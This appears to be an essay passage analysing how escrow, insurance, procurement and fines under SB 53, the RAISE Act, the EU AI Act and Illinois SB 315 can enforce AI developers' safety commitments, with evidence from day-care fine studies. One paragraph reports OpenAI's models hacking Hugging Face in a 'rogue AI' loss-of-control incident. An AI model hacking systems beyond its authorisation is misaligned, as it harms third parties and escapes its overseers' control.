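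Escrow puts the developer's own money at risk. The developer deposits a sum with an independent holder, who returns it if an auditor finds that the developer kept its promise and otherwise gives it to a charity or public fund. To deter a developer financially, the deposit must be larger than what the developer would gain by breaking the promise. If a developer's research compute costs $10 billion a year, cutting the share spent on safety from 10 to 8 per cent frees $200 million for other work. A developer that cared only about money would forfeit a $50 million deposit to do that.

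A large deposit, however, gives the developer a strong reason to pressure the auditor. If the developer loses the whole $200 million for missing its target by a tenth of a percentage point, a dispute over one mislabelled project could be worth $200 million. Taking $100 million for each percentage point of shortfall would be better, because a tenth of a point would then cost $10 million. Whoever holds the deposit also needs to have the cash. American coal companies must guarantee the cost of restoring land before they mine it, but some states accepted large companies' own promises to pay, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

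An insured developer pays a premium based on the insurer's view of the risk, and the insurer pays for covered harm after its own investigators or a court establish the loss. A good audit could lower the premium. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover for those risks in public contracts. A developer can game insurance by hiding bad news when applying for cover, or by buying a policy that excludes the most likely disasters.

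Even an honest insurance policy gives a developer little incentive to prevent the worst outcomes, because insurers cap payouts. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the expected claim is only $1 million. The insurer can't offer much more than a $1 million discount for removing the danger entirely.

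Government contracts offer a larger reward. A government can refuse to buy from a developer until its officials, or an auditor they accept, find that the developer meets certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend including audits in these conditions, with stronger requirements for health and defence. The audit should cover the whole company, because a developer could otherwise pass by selling the government a carefully tested version of its product while neglecting the one it sells to everyone else. A contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment under a federal contract can owe three times the government's loss, so lying is risky. But buyers don't always want more safeguards. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government used its buying power against a developer that insisted on limits.

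### Fines for broken safety commitments

Legislators can also impose a penalty that the developer never agreed to. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids them to make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates similar duties. It also lets regulators write more detailed rules, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes.

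The European Union's AI Act itself requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission, which gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, can fine a developer that breaches these requirements or gives it misleading information. It can also restrict the model's sale.

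The fines differ enormously in size. The third column shows how long a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year would take to earn the maximum:

| Law | Maximum fine | Time to earn it | Outside audit required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes | No |
| RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | About half an hour | No |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 11 days | No, but the code calls for outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |

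SB 1047, a much stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly independent audits. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the bill set fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, those limits would be $100 million and $300 million. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy lobbying by the industry.

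Illinois is the exception because its Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to commission a yearly independent audit. Dunne (2026) wrote that month that no other American jurisdiction did so. The requirement begins on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors must be free of specified conflicts of interest and must report any material departure from the law. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and to give the audit report to a state agency and the attorney general, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). An official could therefore see whether the redactions hid something important, which METR's readers cannot do. But the auditor checks compliance with a framework the developer wrote, so a company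 can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

SB 53 did not cover a serious incident in July, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One likely reason is that the law treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if somebody dies or is injured. In August OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By December the attorney general and a state senator were introducing a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

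Supporters of SB 53 never meant its fines to be enough on their own. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy, in which companies design and disclose their own precautions and government bodies check the claims. They concede that California still needs stronger means of evaluation and fuller reports of serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state laws on advanced AI. The states may therefore not have time to build on transparency requirements.

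### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine may increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait when parents collected their children late. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents who arrived more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, less than $3, on top of a monthly fee of about $380. The researchers removed the fine twelve weeks later.

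| Average late pickups per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt a duty to the teachers but, once fined, felt they were buying a service. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that the fine led parents to conclude that 10 shekels was the worst penalty they faced. Before then, nobody had told parents what would happen if they were late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child.

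*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reports that the same researchers found this result again in a second set of centres, but it is not a general law. When Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in online surveys for *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine. Such predictions are weaker evidence than the parents' actual behaviour.

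A French town had more success with real parents. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes how Asnières-sur-Seine consulted parents before it introduced a fine for late pickup in 2013 and explained how lateness burdened staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The study had no comparison group and can't show which feature mattered most.

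A large company can treat a fine as a price even if it never felt a duty to comply. If releasing a model a week early brings in $100 million, a $1 million fine is a minor expense, and the chance of escaping detection lowers the expected cost further. For the Haifa result to occur, the fine must also weaken a restraint that was already there. This could happen at an AI developer, where an engineer who objects to an unsafe release would have a weaker argument if her managers could answer that the company had budgeted for the fine. With a cap of $1 million, executives also know the most the state can take for each violation, though they still have to worry about shareholder lawsuits and stricter laws.

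There seems to be no direct evidence on AI developers, but American coal mines again provide some on how companies respond to penalties. A 2006 law allowed fines of up to $220,000 for a "flagrant" violation. After a mine received one, its injuries fell by 20 per cent and its productivity by 6 per cent, according to *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020). The lost output cost 1.3 times as much as the reduction in injuries saved, so these companies changed how they operated rather than just paying the fine. The fine may not have been the only cause, since inspectors probably also watched a mine more closely after a flagrant violation.

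SB 53 resembles the Haifa fine because its cap is the same for every company and tiny compared with a large developer's income. The EU's rules are closer to the French design because fines grow with revenue and a company can be excluded from the market. California could also make more use of publicity. If an audited breach lowered a listed developer's share price by the extra 1.4 percentage points seen in mining, a company worth $1 trillion would lose $14 billion in value, 14,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. AI investors may react less strongly than mining investors, but the Illinois audits should start to provide evidence on this after 2028.
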